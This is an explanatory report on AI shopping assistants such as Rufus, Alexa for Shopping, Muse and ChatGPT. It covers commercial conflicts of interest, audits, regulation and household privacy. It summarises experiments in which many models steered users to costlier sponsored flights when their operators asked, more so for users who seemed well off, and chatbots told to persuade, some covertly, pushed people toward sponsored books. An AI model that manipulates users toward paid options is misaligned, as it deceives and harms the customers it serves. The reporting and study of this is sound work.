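AI products can behave differently from the models inside them. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries.

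That confidence could mislead people, because the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The researchers also sent the same questions to the developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. On average, the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. Experiments such as ACES, which use the models directly, are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens in Muse or Alexa for Shopping.

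At least one study has audited Rufus, Amazon's own assistant. For *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), researchers opened a new Amazon account and typed questions to Rufus by hand in the mobile app. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English. The audit was not designed to test whether Rufus favoured products that earn Amazon more.

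Alexa for Shopping would be harder to audit because its answers can depend on past orders and on conversations with an Echo. A new account would show only the answers that a customer with no history gets. Auditors would need several accounts with realistic histories, and would have to vary one thing at a time.

### How each company could profit from steering

Amazon earns more from some recommendations than from others, because sellers pay for some of the prompts in its assistant and Amazon also has its own brands. If two blenders suit a customer equally well, Amazon has a reason to recommend the one it earns more from.

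Outside agents have conflicts of interest too. Meta plans to take a cut of purchases made through Muse. Its advertising business could also profit from knowing what people want to buy, though Meta promises to keep the two apart. OpenAI sells adverts in ChatGPT. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that it extended them to 31 European markets in August 2026 and that they are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should not influence their assistants' ordinary answers.

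Many models will steer users toward sponsored options if the company running them asks. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights. The models' instructions suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the company a commission. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

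*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and found that a short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably makes it hard to overlook that one flight costs twice as much as another, but people who trust their assistant have little reason to ask for one.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how such steering affects people. They secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from it.

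| How the readers shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Showing sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled their share compared with ordinary search. The warning and labels reduced that share only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. Readers may not have lost much, since those in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead, though a bad choice would cost more with a $600 television.

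An assistant could also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If it asks how quiet a blender should be but never mentions price, expensive blenders will look better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this idea in simulated shopping but has no evidence from real customers.

All these experiments show what companies could do. None tested whether Amazon or Meta has given its shopping agent instructions of this kind.

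### When accurate advice leads to a worse purchase

Even an assistant that ranks products correctly can leave some customers worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which shoppers focus too much on whatever stands out, such as price.

Suppose three vacuum cleaners are worth $200, $140 and $90 to a customer. The store sells the best for $120 and the most basic for $40. Because price stands out, the customer gives differences in quality only three-quarters of their true weight. The best one is worth $110 more than the basic one, but the customer counts that as only $82.50. That is still more than the $80 difference in price, so the customer buys the best one and gains $80, its $200 value minus its $120 price.

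Now the store adds an assistant that can also recommend the middle vacuum, which another shop sells for $65. The price of the best one falls to $118, and the assistant correctly shows the customer the best and middle ones. The $60 difference in quality feels like $45 to the customer, less than the $53 difference in price, so they buy the middle one. They gain $75, which is $5 less than before, even though the assistant showed them their best option at a lower price.

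An agent that chose for the customer would have bought the best vacuum and left them $82 ahead. But the model gives the agent an exact measure of how much the customer values quality. The agents in ACES and Magentic Marketplace were much less reliable, so letting an agent choose could easily replace the customer's mistake with a different one.

### What regulators can do

The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Amazon illegally maintains a monopoly, partly by discouraging sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. They also allege that Amazon fills search results with irrelevant adverts and ranks its own products above ones it knows are better. Amazon denies breaking the law. As of late 2025, the trial was scheduled for February 2027.

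The FTC brought the case before Rufus existed, so a ruling may barely address AI assistants. But if the court ordered Amazon to stop favouring its own products in search, the order could be read as covering the AI answers that now come from the same search bar.

Consumer protection law applies more directly. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. This standard should cover a chatbot's recommendations as well as a website's. But the book experiment suggests that disclosure alone may not protect people, because most readers who knew about the sponsorship still chose a sponsored book.

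In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that AI agents doing the work of human agents should have similar legal duties to their clients. She also wants audits and strong protection against surveillance. Without such rules, she argues, users should at least understand when an agent works for a company. A legal duty to the user seems reasonable for Muse, which Meta promotes as working on the user's behalf. It fits Alexa for Shopping less well, since few people expect a shop's own assistant to send them to a cheaper competitor, though customers do need to know that it is the shop's assistant.

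Politicians have so far paid more attention to advertising in chatbots than to shopping agents. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*.

The European Union went further on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that OpenAI must now deal with systemic risks, including risks to people who buy online, and accept independent audits and researchers' requests for data. Such access could help reveal whether payments affect ChatGPT's recommendations, which outsiders can hardly establish by questioning the chatbot.

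### Household conversations and shopping

Alexa for Shopping can draw on what people say at home. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and had not fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. Amazon disputed the charges.

The new assistant makes those conversations commercially useful. The headphone experiment suggests that software could estimate what a household can afford from how its members talk about products, even if nobody mentions money. A right to delete only the recordings would not remove that estimate.

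Outside agents have this problem too. Someone who gives Muse access to their messages may reveal more to Meta than they would to Amazon through a kitchen speaker. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also cite research that found that several popular assistants, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, shared consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. A customer who leaves Amazon's assistant for privacy reasons would need to check where the new one sends their data.
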